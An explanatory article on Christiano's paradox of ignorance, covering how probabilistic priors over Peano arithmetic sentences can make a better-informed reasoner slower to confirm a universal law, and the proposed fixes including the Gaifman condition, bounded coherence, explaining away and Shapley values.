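# Christiano's paradox of ignorance: why knowing more mathematics can slow learning, and the priors proposed to avoid it

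## Probabilities for mathematical sentences

The paradox of ignorance is an argument about how a reasoner with limited computing power learns mathematics. Paul Christiano, then a student at UC Berkeley and a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it in the 2014 technical report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*. The argument compares two reasoners who assign probabilities to mathematical statements by the same method. One can carry out more deductions than the other, yet it seems to need longer to become confident of a true general law, because the cases it has already deduced no longer count as evidence for the law.

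The paradox takes up a small part of Christiano's report. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), the main aim was to find a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updating them on observations. The hard part was relaxing logical consistency enough for a reasoner with limited resources while still letting it draw useful conclusions.

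### Uncertainty about things that are already settled

Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for the 10^100th digit of π. Most people who understand the question will give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. The digit isn't random, since the definition of π fixes it, but nobody has enough time to work it out. Yuan notes that nobody had proved that the digits of π are evenly spread, so these probabilities don't rest on a theorem either. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts.

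Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about what follows from known definitions. Its rules give a statement's logical consequences at least as much probability as the statement itself, so anyone certain of the definition of π must be certain of every digit. People fall far short of that. In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski repeats an example from the logician Haim Gaifman. Marin Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime, which was not disproved until 1903. Combined with his other beliefs about multiplication, his belief about 2^67 − 1 implies that 0 = 1, but it would be silly to conclude that he had no sensible opinions about numbers.

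### Peano arithmetic and its blind spots

Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements requires a precise language for the statements and a precise notion of proof. Most work on this subject uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, .... The axioms specify how addition and multiplication behave and allow proof by induction. A sentence of PA is a claim about numbers built from these operations with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The letters φ and ψ stand for sentences.

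A finite computation can settle some sentences. Let φ(x) be the claim that the even number 2x + 4 is the sum of two primes. Then φ(0) is about 4, which is 2 + 2, and φ(48) is about 100, which is 47 + 53. A computer can check any one of these claims by trying all the pairs. The universal statement "for all x, φ(x)" combines all these claims, which are called its instances. PA can prove every true instance of this kind and refute every false one. The proof is the computation itself, written out step by step, as Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence*.

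If a universal statement is false, a finite check of some instance will show this and give a refutation in PA. If it is true, no number of successful checks amounts to a proof. There may be a proof by induction, or there may be none at all. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, some true sentences can be neither proved nor refuted in it. As Bezhanishvili explains in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Gödel also showed that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency.

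The consistency of PA is itself a universal statement. If we number all the possible proofs, PA is consistent exactly when φ(x) holds for every x, where φ(x) is the claim that proof number x is not a correct derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. Each instance can be checked mechanically. If PA is consistent, the universal statement and all its instances are true, but only the instances are provable in PA. A reasoner who works only from PA's axioms can therefore check instances forever without deducing the universal statement. Any confidence in it has to come from treating the instances as evidence, which requires probabilities.

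### Coherent priors

A prior over sentences assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ of the language before any evidence comes in. Logicians call it coherent if it respects logic completely, which comes down to three conditions:

1. Every provable sentence gets probability 1.
2. Every refutable sentence gets probability 0.
3. For any two sentences, P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

"Provable" here means provable from whichever axioms the prior assumes. Authors word the list differently. Yuan, for instance, adds a separate condition that provably equivalent sentences get the same probability, which the steps below also use. Other familiar rules follow from these conditions. If φ is a theorem, the third condition becomes P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1. If φ implies ψ, then P(φ) can't exceed P(ψ), so a universal statement never gets a higher probability than any of its instances.

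There is a more concrete way to think about coherence. A completion is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every sentence, either it or its negation. It is one full story about what is true. Imagine a tiny language with just two basic claims, A and B, and everything one can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". It has four completions, and one could weight them like this:

| Completion | Weight | "A or B" | "if A then B" |
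|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.4 | true | true |
| A, not B | 0.1 | true | false |
| not A, B | 0.2 | true | true |
| not A, not B | 0.3 | false | true |

Let the probability of a sentence be the total weight of the completions that contain it. Then A gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, "A or B" gets 0.7, and "if A then B" gets 0.9. A prior defined this way is always coherent. In this example, theorems are true in all four rows, contradictions are true in none, and the third condition holds because splitting a group of rows in two leaves their total weight unchanged.

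Conversely, every coherent P for the two claims comes from a weighting of completions. A theorem has probability 1, so splitting it by A and then splitting each half by B gives, by the third condition, four numbers that add up to 1. These are the weights. Splitting "A or B" in the same way gives three pieces equivalent to the first three rows of the table and a fourth that is a contradiction with probability 0, so P(A or B) must be the sum of the first three weights. The same argument works for any other sentence, so coherent priors and weightings of completions are equivalent.

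Arithmetic has infinitely many sentences, so the splitting never stops. A single completion may then have weight zero, just as a single point on a line has length zero, but the completions that agree on some finite set of sentences have a definite total weight. Gaifman proved in 1964 that the correspondence still holds. As Garrabrant and colleagues state the result, any coherent prior corresponds to a probability measure on the complete, consistent extensions of the theory.

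If the prior gives probability 1 to PA, it puts all its weight on completions of PA. These contain every theorem of PA and differ only about sentences that PA leaves undecided. When a universal statement is true but has no proof in PA, some completions contain it, and others contain its negation together with every instance of the statement. This is consistent because those other completions describe number systems with extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the counterexample is one of the extra elements. A coherent prior can therefore give probability 1 to every instance and still give the universal statement a low probability.

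### Why a program can only approach such a prior

Coherence is a strong requirement, because a coherent prior that gives PA probability 1 must also give probability 1 to every theorem of PA. These theorems include every true claim about the output of a computation that halts, such as the correct value of the 10^100th digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues describe such a prior as the state of knowledge a reasoner might reach by thinking forever.

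No program can compute P. If one could print a number within any chosen margin of P(φ) for every sentence φ, a second program could use it to write out a completion of PA, which is impossible by a result that goes back to Gödel. The second program would go through all sentences in a fixed order, keeping a list of those it had accepted. At each new sentence φ, it would compute the probabilities of "everything on the list, and φ" and "everything on the list, and not φ" with ever smaller margins of error until one was clearly above zero. At least one must be positive, because they add up to the probability of the list so far, which is positive. The program would then add the corresponding sentence, φ or not φ, to the list.

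A contradictory list would have probability 0, so the list stays consistent. For the same reason, it never includes the negation of a PA theorem. The result would be a completion of PA that a program can print, but no such completion exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls PA "essentially incomplete", which means that any consistent theory formed by adding axioms that a program can list is also incomplete.

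Even if no program can compute a prior P exactly, a program may be able to approximate it. A prior is approximable if some program takes a sentence φ and a number n, which measures effort, and prints an estimate that converges to P(φ) as n grows. One way to build such a program is to start from candidate sets of sentences, which may be inconsistent, and spend n steps searching each for a contradiction. The program discards any candidate in which it finds one. Every inconsistent candidate has a contradiction that can be proved in finitely many steps, so a long enough search will find it, and the consistent candidates will remain. Demski proved that estimates of this kind converge to the right values for the prior he had defined.

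The program can't determine how close its current estimate is to the value it is approaching. Its estimate for a sentence may stay at 0.3 for a billion steps and then jump to 1 when the program finds a proof, and no general formula bounds the length of the shortest proof. Demski observes that until a proof is found, the approximation treats a provable sentence exactly like an unprovable one, with a probability based on how well the sentence fits the evidence and the connections found so far.

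In this setting, more computing power means a larger n, so the search finds more proofs, more sentences settle at 1 or 0, and the estimates as a whole get closer to the prior. Individual estimates can still move away from their final values along the way. Garrabrant and colleagues object that convergence guarantees little about the estimates at any finite stage, since a program could give the digits of π ridiculous probabilities until it computes them and still converge to a coherent prior.

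### Priors before 2014

Gaifman founded much of this theory in his 1964 paper, and in 1982 he and Snir developed it in detail for the sentences of arithmetic. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) extended the theory to higher-order logic, where variables can also range over functions, and constructed priors under which instances can confirm universal statements. These constructions use the Gaifman condition, which ties the probability of a universal statement to the probabilities of longer and longer lists of its instances. In 2012, Demski defined a prior by drawing sentences at random and discarding any that contradict the earlier ones, and he showed that it is approximable.

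Demski modelled his prior on an older one for predicting sequences, the Solomonoff distribution, named after Ray Solomonoff. Take a universal machine, that is, a computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as its input. Write M(x) for the chance that its output begins with the string of bits x. To predict what comes after x, consider only the runs whose output begins with x, and see what share of their probability goes on with a 1: the answer is M(x1)/M(x). A program of 20 bits comes up by chance about once in a million tries. If it prints 010101 forever, it contributes that one in a million to every string in the pattern, however long, whereas a direct guess at the first thousand bits would succeed with a chance of 2^−1000. Patterns with short programs therefore dominate the predictions. (Some runs stop printing, so the chances of a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than 1, and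 one then rescales them.)

M is attractive because it is general. For any computable way of assigning probabilities to sequences, M(x) is at least some fixed fraction of the probability that method gives x, so M needs at most a constant amount of extra evidence to reach the same conclusions. However, M is a distribution over bits and has no logic built in. Demski points out that if we number all sentences and let bit k stand for the truth of sentence k, updating M on the truth of A still leaves some probability on "not A", because the two sentences are only different positions in the string.

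### Conditioning

The standard way to learn from evidence is conditioning, which means dropping the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. In the table above, learning "A or B" removes the last row. The other three rows have a total probability of 0.7, so the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. In Yuan's example from arithmetic, someone who accepts PA and then comes to believe that PA is consistent drops every completion that contains the negation of that claim.

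The rule is often easier to use with odds, the probability of a hypothesis H divided by the probability of its negation. On learning E,

new odds = old odds × P(E given H) / P(E given not H).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The philosopher David Corfield gives a mathematical example in a comment under Yuan's post. Suppose you have worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it, or odds of 1 to 1. A friend tells you that when the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula is certain to pass this test. Corfield supposes a probability of 0.1 that the formula is wrong and passes anyway, so a wrong formula passes with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.2 = 5, the new odds are 5 to 1, and your confidence rises to about 83%.

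Universal statements work the same way. If H is "for all x, φ(x)" and E is one of its instances, then H implies E, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio P(E | H)/P(E | not H) is 1. The less probable E would be if H were false, the more learning E raises the odds of H. If that probability is 1/2, the odds double. But if E already has probability 1 and H isn't certain, the ratio is 1/1 and the odds don't change. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, in which a theory seems to gain no support from explaining a fact that everybody was already sure of.

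A coherent reasoner would have learned nothing from the friend in Corfield's example. The area formula can be proved right for a ring, so the reasoner would have given that fact probability 1 from the start, along with the answer to whether the formula is correct. You could learn from the remark only because you hadn't done the algebra. A reasoner who approximates a coherent prior is somewhere in between, and an instance φ(x) can reach probability 1 for it in two ways. It may observe that φ(x) holds and condition on that, in which case the odds formula gives the effect on the universal statement. Or it may find a proof of φ(x) through its own search, a case the odds formula doesn't cover.

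## Christiano's argument that more deduction can slow learning

According to the abstract MIRI published, Christiano's report deals in part with how observations can provide evidence about abstract mathematical facts. Section 6.1.5 describes two agents trying to learn from observations whether a universal statement H, "for all x, φ(x)", is true. Both agents use the same definition of a prior P and the same axioms, which we can take to be those of PA. H is true, but PA can't prove it, so neither agent can settle the question by deduction.

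The agents differ only in computing power. The strong agent can compute its approximation of P further than the weak agent, so it finds more proofs, including proofs of more instances φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Both agents also have a machine that computes whether φ(x) holds for any x they enter, but it gets slower as x grows.

In *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*, Gietelink Oldenziel explains why the strong agent can learn more slowly than the weak one, even though it can deduce more. Each new value of φ(x) surprises the weak agent, and so gives it evidence about H. It can ask about a few small numbers, get quick answers and form a reasonable view of the general law. The strong agent has already deduced those cases and given them probability 1, so it learns nothing when the machine confirms them. It has to ask about numbers for which it cannot deduce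 the answer, and the machine takes much longer to answer those.

### The test case

Suppose both agents give H a probability of 0.1. If H is false, suppose that each instance holds with probability 1/2, independently of the others, as if someone had flipped a coin for each number. The odds of H then start at 1 to 9, and by the odds formula every true instance doubles them. After n true instances the odds are 2^n to 9, which as a probability is

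P(H given n true instances) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · 2^−n).

This comes to 0.18 after one instance, 0.47 after three and 0.991 after ten.

Now suppose the machine needs 2^x seconds for instance x, so φ(0) takes one second, φ(1) takes two, and φ(9) takes 512. The weak agent gets its first ten answers in 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

The strong agent has already deduced φ(0) to φ(19), and we assume it still gives H a probability of 0.1. Its first new instance is φ(20), which takes 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days. The first ten new instances, φ(20) to φ(29), together take 2^30 − 2^20 seconds, or about 34 years.

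| Time on the machine | Weak agent's probability for H | Strong agent's probability for H |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 7 seconds | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| 17 minutes | 0.991 | 0.1 |
| 12 days | 0.99999 | 0.18 |
| 85 days | above 0.99999 | 0.47 |
| 34 years | above 0.99999 | 0.991 |

The size of the gap depends on how quickly the machine slows down. If instance x took only x + 1 seconds, the weak agent would need 55 seconds for its ten instances and the strong agent would need 255 seconds, a difference that few people would call a paradox.

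### Where the strong agent's 0.1 comes from

If the strong agent had conditioned on each of the twenty instances as it deduced them, it would have been nearly certain of H before it touched the machine. Its odds on H would have doubled twenty times, to 2^20 to 9, which is a probability of about 0.99999. The whole delay therefore comes from the assumption that deduction took the instances to probability 1 without raising the probability of H.

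It helps to look at where the probability goes. Before either agent has deduced or observed anything, there are three possibilities:

- H is true, with probability 0.1.
- H is false, but the first twenty instances all hold. This has probability 0.9 · 2^−20, or a little under one in a million.
- H is false and at least one of the first twenty instances fails. This has nearly all of the remaining 0.9.

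Conditioning on the twenty instances rules out the last possibility and rescales the other two, so H ends up with almost all the probability. The strong agent in the test case has also ruled out the last possibility, but it has moved all of that probability to the second one and none to H, so the second is now about a million times as probable as before.

Demski makes the same point in a reply to *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*. He compares an ignorant prior p1 with a prior p2 that gives H the same probability but already assigns probability 1 to two of its instances. Updating p1 on those instances would raise the probability of H, so keeping it unchanged in p2 requires damaging the relationship between the instances and H. Given the same two instances, p2 must therefore assign H a lower probability than p1 does. In the test case, p1 gives H a probability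 of 0.31 after two instances, while p2 still gives it 0.1.

Gietelink Oldenziel thinks a better-informed agent can be justified in assigning the lower probability. An agent can also easily assign it by accident, because a program that approximates a prior usually treats a proved sentence like a new axiom, and for many priors this gives different probabilities from conditioning on the sentence (the two-update problem).

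### Christiano's way out and the extreme case

Christiano's argument is informal, and he suggests several ways to avoid the problem. In the one that later discussion took up, a good approximation of P might raise the probability of H whenever it deduces a new instance, by exactly as much as if the agent had conditioned on the machine reporting that instance. The strong agent would then start at 0.99999 in the test case and stay ahead of the weak one.

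This is hard to arrange. As the strong agent's computing power grows without limit, its estimates approach P. If P is coherent and gives PA probability 1, it already gives every true instance of H probability 1, so checking a million instances leaves a P(H) of 0.1 unchanged. The remaining 0.9 belongs to completions in which the only counterexamples to H are extra elements, and checking ordinary numbers can't rule out those completions.

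Some priors like this are approximable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) constructs approximable priors by mixing completions of PA. Each completion comes from a procedure that starts with the axioms and goes through all sentences in a fixed order. It adds each sentence unless the list so far refutes it, in which case it adds the negation. A program can do this in the limit by adding sentences provisionally and revising the list whenever it finds a refutation. Running the procedure once from PA with H added and once from PA with "not H" added, then giving the two results weights of 0.1 and 0.9, produces a coherent, approximable prior in which no instance ever changes the probability of H.

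This is a problem for Christiano's way out, because an approximation must converge to the prior it approximates. In the test case, if the odds of H doubled with every deduced instance, the estimate for H would approach 1. But the estimate must converge to P(H) = 0.1, so the program would eventually have to reverse the increases. The increases can last only if P(H) = 1, even though PA doesn't prove H.

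### The Gaifman condition

There is a well-known condition on priors that would have this effect. The Gaifman condition requires a universal statement to be exactly as probable as the limit of its finite conjunctions:

P(for all x, φ(x)) = limit, as n grows, of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(n)).

In any coherent prior, the left side is at most as large as the right, because the universal statement implies each of the conjunctions. The Gaifman condition requires the two sides to be equal. The weak agent's probabilities in the test case meet this condition for H, because the first n instances together have probability 0.1 + 0.9 · 2^−n, which falls towards 0.1, the probability of H. In the extreme case, every conjunction has probability 1 and H has probability 0.1, so the two sides differ by 0.9.

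Hutter and colleagues proved that this gap determines whether instances can confirm a law. The probability of H given its first n instances tends to 1 exactly when P(H) is positive and the probability of their conjunction tends to P(H). This is because H implies its instances, so the probability of H given the first n of them is P(H) divided by the probability of their conjunction, and that fraction approaches 1 only if the denominator tends to P(H).

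The Gaifman condition is also natural. If a numbered list includes every swan, then "all swans are white" means that the first is white, the second is white, and so on. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition holds if every object has a name in the language. In arithmetic, this assumption means that there are no numbers besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, which most people already believe.

But for arithmetic the condition turns out to be far too strong. Mercier and colleagues show that a coherent prior that gives PA probability 1 and meets the Gaifman condition must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The proof goes up from simple sentences to complicated ones:

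1. If a finite computation can settle a sentence, PA proves or refutes it, so its probability is already 1 or 0, and correctly so.
2. Take "for all x, φ(x)", where every φ(x) already has the correct probability. If all of them are true, every finite conjunction has probability 1, and so does the limit. If φ(k) is false, every conjunction that includes it has probability 0, and again so does the limit.
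3. "There is an x such that φ(x)" is the negation of "for all x, not φ(x)", so its probability is correct too.

Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one that begins with finitely many "for all" and "there is" phrases, followed by something a finite computation can check once the numbers are given. Finitely many of these steps therefore give any sentence its correct probability. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that for every n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. For each fixed n, step 3 gives the correct probability to "there is such a p", and step 2 then gives the correct probability to the whole conjecture. The prior would have to give the conjecture probability 1 or 0, whichever is right, before anyone had found a proof.

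No approximable prior can do this, because of Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic holds for exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. If such a formula existed, one could construct a sentence L equivalent to "the formula does not hold for the code number of L", and L would be true exactly if it was false. An approximable prior that met the Gaifman condition would give us such a formula. The language of arithmetic can describe what a program does, so it can express "from some stage on, the program's estimates for sentence number s stay above 1/2". If the estimates converged to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods, that formula would define truth. Mercier and colleagues use Tarski's theorem to show more generally that no formula of arithmetic, however complicated, can define a prior that gives PA probability 1 and meets the condition.

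Christiano's way out doesn't need all of this. P only has to give probability 1 to the true universal statements with checkable instances, and can leave sentences like the twin prime conjecture uncertain. But no coherent, approximable prior does that for all such statements. Suppose we had a device that could tell whether any given program ever halts. We could use it to find out how close an estimate of P is, by asking whether a search for a later and clearly different estimate would ever succeed. The procedure that turns a computable prior into a completion of PA would then work for P, and the completion would contain every true universal statement of this kind, including "this program never halts" for each program that never does. The completion would therefore be right about every question the device can answer. But Gödel's argument that no program can print a completion of PA also shows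 that no program using the device can print a completion like this one. So an approximable prior can reward deduced instances as the way out requires for some universal statements, but not for all.

Many researchers didn't want P to give unprovable truths probability 1. They reason that once a prior gives a sentence probability 0, no evidence can raise it, so 0 should be reserved for sentences that contradict the axioms. In *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, Garrabrant lists it as a very basic desirable property that P(s) = 1 only when s is provable, and notes that many proposed priors have it. Hutter and colleagues point out that this requirement is incompatible with the Gaifman condition. If a prior has the property and takes PA for granted, every true universal statement that PA can't prove is like H in the extreme case, with a probability below 1 that no instance can raise.

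### Coherence over a finite stock of sentences

The extreme case depends on a prior that is coherent over all sentences. Christiano had already worked on a more modest approach at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a short write-up of results by Christiano, himself and others, Hahn (2013) imagines a mathematician with finite memory who considers only a limited set S of sentences. The rules of coherence apply only within S, so two equivalent sentences must have the same probability only if some proof of their equivalence uses only sentences from S. The mathematician can be certain of the axioms and their simple consequences and still be unsure of any sentence whose proof requires sentences outside S.

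With such a prior, we can describe the weak and the strong agent as the same mathematician with a smaller and a larger S. If S contains H and its first ten instances but not the computations that prove them, the rules of coherence allow the probabilities of the test case. If we add the computations to S, the instances must have probability 1. The rules don't determine how the probability of H should then change, because they relate the probabilities of sentences for a fixed S, not the probabilities before and after S grows.

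The participants therefore looked for further properties that a good prior should have. Hahn lists four:

- A program should be able to compute the prior from S and quickly approximate the effect of conditioning on a new axiom.
- As S grows to include all sentences, the prior should approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which the sentences came in.
- A sentence of length ℓ should get a probability of at least 2^−ℓ unless coherence forces it to 0.
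- After conditioning on a statistical statement, such as that 90% of φ(0), φ(1), ..., φ(N) are true, each single instance should have a probability of about 0.9, unless logic dictates otherwise.

The third property gives every law that S doesn't refute a positive starting probability, which is one of the two things a law needs for its instances to confirm it. The second property leads back to the extreme case in the limit, at least if the mathematician is certain of PA. Most of the workshop's discussion was about the fourth, which is hard to state precisely and which Demski's prior doesn't satisfy.

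The random draws behind Demski's prior favour short sentences over long ones. Let φ(0), φ(1) and so on be claims that the axioms do not constrain, so that each has probability 1/2. Now condition on the statement that exactly 90% of the first 10^100 of them are true. Fair coin flips would almost never produce this result, so in nearly all the runs consistent with this statement, Demski's process drew the statement itself, or something that implies it, early on. The process then still settles individual instances by fair coin flips. After about 2 · 10^99 flips, half have come out false, which is as many false instances as the statement allows, so the remaining 8 · 10^99 must all be true.

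If the process reached the instances in a random order, this would be fine. A fifth of them would have a probability of 1/2 and the rest would be certain, for an average of 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 1 = 0.9. But it tends to reach short sentences first, so φ(0) keeps a probability of about 0.5. The same happens with some enormous numbers that have short descriptions. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* gives the example of the last hundred digits of the integer part of 7^7^7^7 · π. Nobody has any reason to think this number is special, but its instance also gets a probability of about 0.5.

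Hahn's example goes from a general statement to single instances, while Christiano's two agents go from instances to a general statement. Still, the odds formula connects the two directions. If φ(0) has a probability of about 0.5 whether the 90% statement is true or false, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and learning φ(0) changes the probability of the 90% statement almost not at all. A strict universal statement doesn't have this problem, since it implies each of its instances. But a law with exceptions would get hardly any support from the small cases, which are the ones an agent can check with little computation.

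The workshop produced some ideas for a repair, but Hahn considered none of them a complete proposal. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent prior that maximises a quantity similar to entropy, with short sentences counting for more. Hahn thought it more promising to change the evidence. One would condition on "an instance drawn at random, with short ones more likely, is true with probability 90%" instead of "90% of the instances are true". A run in which half of the short instances failed would then violate the statement, because the short instances carry most of the weight. However, the mathematician's language cannot express these weights, so one would have to add symbols for them and extend the definition of coherence to cover those symbols.

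## The view that the better-informed agent makes no mistake

Gietelink Oldenziel doubts the assumption behind the search for a better prior, that something is wrong with the strong agent. He argues in *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* that an agent who knows more will often know other reasons why the instances hold. Those reasons reduce the support that the instances give to the universal statement H. The weak agent knows of no other explanation for a run of true instances, so it gives H all the credit. If it learned of the other reasons, it should lower its confidence in H too.

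### Explaining away

Statisticians call this effect "explaining away". A wet lawn in the morning is evidence of rain, but it is much weaker evidence for someone who knows that the sprinkler ran all night.

To see it with numbers, keep the probabilities of the test case and add a second possible reason, C, for the first three instances. C might be a theorem about numbers below 3. It implies φ(0), φ(1) and φ(2) and has no bearing on later cases. Suppose C has a probability of 0.2 whether or not H is true. If neither H nor C holds, each instance is a coin flip as before, so all three hold with probability 1/8. The three instances then have a combined probability of 0.2 + 0.8 · 1/8 = 0.3 if H is false, and

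P(H given the three instances) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · 0.3) = 0.27.

If the agent learns that C is true, its probability for H falls back to 0.1. Given C, the three instances were certain to hold whether or not H is true, so they are not evidence for H. An agent that knew C from the beginning would stay at 0.1, like the strong agent. An agent that had never thought of C would rise to 0.47, like the weak agent in the test case, and on Gietelink Oldenziel's view it would be the one that had raised its probability too much.

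Arithmetic has examples of this. The number x² + x + 41 is prime for every x from 0 to 39, which looks like strong evidence that it is always prime, but at x = 40 it equals 41 · 41. One known fact of algebra explains all forty primes and doesn't extend to larger x. Someone who knew that fact would have been right to treat the forty primes as weak evidence for a general law.

### Reasons that don't explain anything away

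The calculation assumes that C is equally probable whether or not H is true. An unnamed commenter in the same thread objects that this doesn't fit the strong agent's reasons, which are just direct computations of φ(x) for small x. The commenter grants that true instances wouldn't support H if an adversary showed you only numbers for which φ(x) holds, since you would see the same thing if H were false. But nobody selected the strong agent's cases, and its computation of φ(0) could have returned "false". In the test case, a successful computation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as a true answer from the machine. We have no reason to expect large cases to fail just because these ones are small and easy to compute.

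Demski goes further. He accepts the argument from explaining away if the reasons share a form that covers the first few cases and then stops, as with the forty primes. But if the reasons are unrelated, he thinks each new one makes the pattern stranger, because each explains only its own instance and nothing explains why they all turn out true. He thinks the probability of H should then go up.

A small change to the example supports him. Suppose that for each true instance the agent has an even chance of finding a separate argument for it. If H is true, the agent finds one for a given x with probability 1/2. If H is false, the probability is 1/4, because the instance is false half the time. The likelihood ratio is again 2, so three unrelated explanations raise H to 0.47, as three instances without explanations do. C had no such effect because its probability didn't depend on H.

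Gietelink Oldenziel replied to the commenter that he had meant other evidence that leads the agent to believe the instances, not direct computation. He agreed that seeing instances should raise confidence in H even for an agent that has such evidence. In doing so he conceded most of the point. Christiano's strong agent differs from the weak one only in computing power, so its advantage is direct computation. The defence works for a different agent, one with special knowledge about small numbers.

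### Averaging over orders of learning

He also claimed that his other proposal would produce the increase he had agreed to. It starts from the fact that the effect of a piece of information depends on when one learns it. In the example with C, the three instances raise the probability of H by 0.17 if one learns them before C, but don't change it if one learns them after. Gietelink Oldenziel wants a measure that doesn't depend on the order and suggests the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint project among its members. To calculate it, one goes through every order in which the facts could have arrived, notes how much each fact changes the probability of H when it arrives, and averages the changes for each fact.

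| Order of learning | Change from the three instances | Change from C |
|---|---|---|
| instances, then C | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| C, then instances | 0 | 0 |
| average | +0.085 | −0.085 |

The Shapley value gives the instances positive credit even if the agent learned C first, but it leaves the agent's confidence in H unchanged. An agent that knows both facts gives H a probability of 0.1 whichever it learned first, because conditioning leads to the same final probability in either order and only the sizes of the steps differ. The credits add up to the total change, which is zero here. The Shapley value only divides credit for a belief, so it doesn't address the complaint that the strong agent's belief is too low.

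The values in the table also depend on whose probabilities are used. The strong agent's own prior gives the instances probability 1, so they change nothing in any order and their average contribution is zero. Getting +0.085 requires a prior that gives them a probability below 1.

### What the strong agent expects to learn

Demski offers, but ends up rejecting, a second defence of the strong agent, which is that it has missed nothing by its own standards. This builds on his point that, given the same two instances, the strong agent must assign H a lower probability than the weak one, 0.1 instead of 0.31. Demski writes of the strong agent, "It doesn't think it should learn from them!"

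One can check this by scoring the two probabilities. The squared error of a probability is the square of its distance from the truth, where a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The strong agent thinks H is true with probability 0.1, so if it stays at 0.1, it expects an error of

0.1 · 0.9² + 0.9 · 0.1² = 0.09.

If the strong agent copied the weak agent's 0.31, it would expect an error of about 0.13. As far as the strong agent can tell, the weak agent has jumped to a conclusion.

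This is a weak defence, because every agent with coherent probabilities passes the same test. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so an agent always expects its own probabilities to score at least as well as any others. A stubborn agent who gave H a probability of one in a billion after a million true instances would also expect to do worse by changing its mind. Demski is unconvinced for a different reason. He takes the point of Christiano's example to be that a more accurate prior need not lead to a more accurate posterior (the probabilities an agent has after conditioning on the evidence).

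### A more accurate prior with a less accurate posterior

Christiano calls one agent better informed without saying how to measure that. Demski proposes measuring the accuracy of each prior, and asks whether a more accurate prior can fail to lead to a more accurate posterior under a proper scoring rule. He leaves the question open but suspects it might be easy to investigate.

The test case is enough to answer this view. It uses three sentences, H, φ(0) and φ(1), all assumed to be true. The ignorant prior gives H a probability of 0.1 and each instance 0.1 + 0.9 · 1/2 = 0.55. The informed prior also gives H 0.1 but gives each instance 1. Both agents then observe the two instances and condition on them.

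| Squared error | Ignorant, before | Informed, before | Ignorant, after | Informed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| φ(0) | 0.2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| φ(1) | 0.2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| total | 1.215 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

Lower is better, so the informed prior starts ahead and ends behind. A proper scoring rule can therefore violate the principle.

The same reversal occurs under any score that adds up a separate penalty for each sentence, not just squared error, provided the penalty shrinks as the probability gets closer to the truth. Before the evidence, the two priors score the same on H, and the informed prior scores better on the instances. Afterwards, they score the same on the instances, and the ignorant prior scores better on H.

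The result depends on which sentences are scored. Suppose we also score "if φ(0) and φ(1), then H", which is true because H is true. The ignorant prior gives it 1 − 0.9/4 = 0.775, for an error of 0.05. The informed prior gives it 0.1, for an error of 0.81. The totals before the evidence become 1.27 for the ignorant prior and 1.62 for the informed prior, so the informed prior now starts out less accurate. The score now reflects the damaged relationship between the instances and H, which Demski had pointed out, because it includes a sentence about that relationship.

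The principle also fails for the most obvious score that covers all the sentences at once, which is the probability a prior gives to their actual combination of truth values, with a higher probability counting as more accurate. If the informed prior gives H a probability of 0.11 instead of 0.1, the true combination, in which H and both its instances hold, has probability 0.11 under the informed prior and 0.1 under the ignorant one, because H implies its instances. After conditioning on both instances, the probabilities are 0.11 and 0.31. Conditioning on a true fact divides the probability of the true combination by the probability of the fact, so the less an agent expected a fact, the more it gains from learning it.

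So a better-informed agent doesn't always stay ahead. But the calculation doesn't show that the informed agent was irrational, because it assumes that H is true. Suppose H is false but its first two instances hold. The ignorant agent's probability for H again rises to 0.31, and its error on H is now 0.095, while the informed agent's is 0.01. The informed agent is ahead both before and after seeing the two instances. Which prior we should want depends on how often statements like H are true when their first two instances are, and we can't learn that from the score in a single case.

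The result is also compatible with a weaker demand, that a good reasoner should expect its later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its current ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists this as a desirable property. The condition compares a reasoner with its own future self, so the strong agent could meet it and still fall behind an agent that started out knowing less.

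### The problem of old evidence

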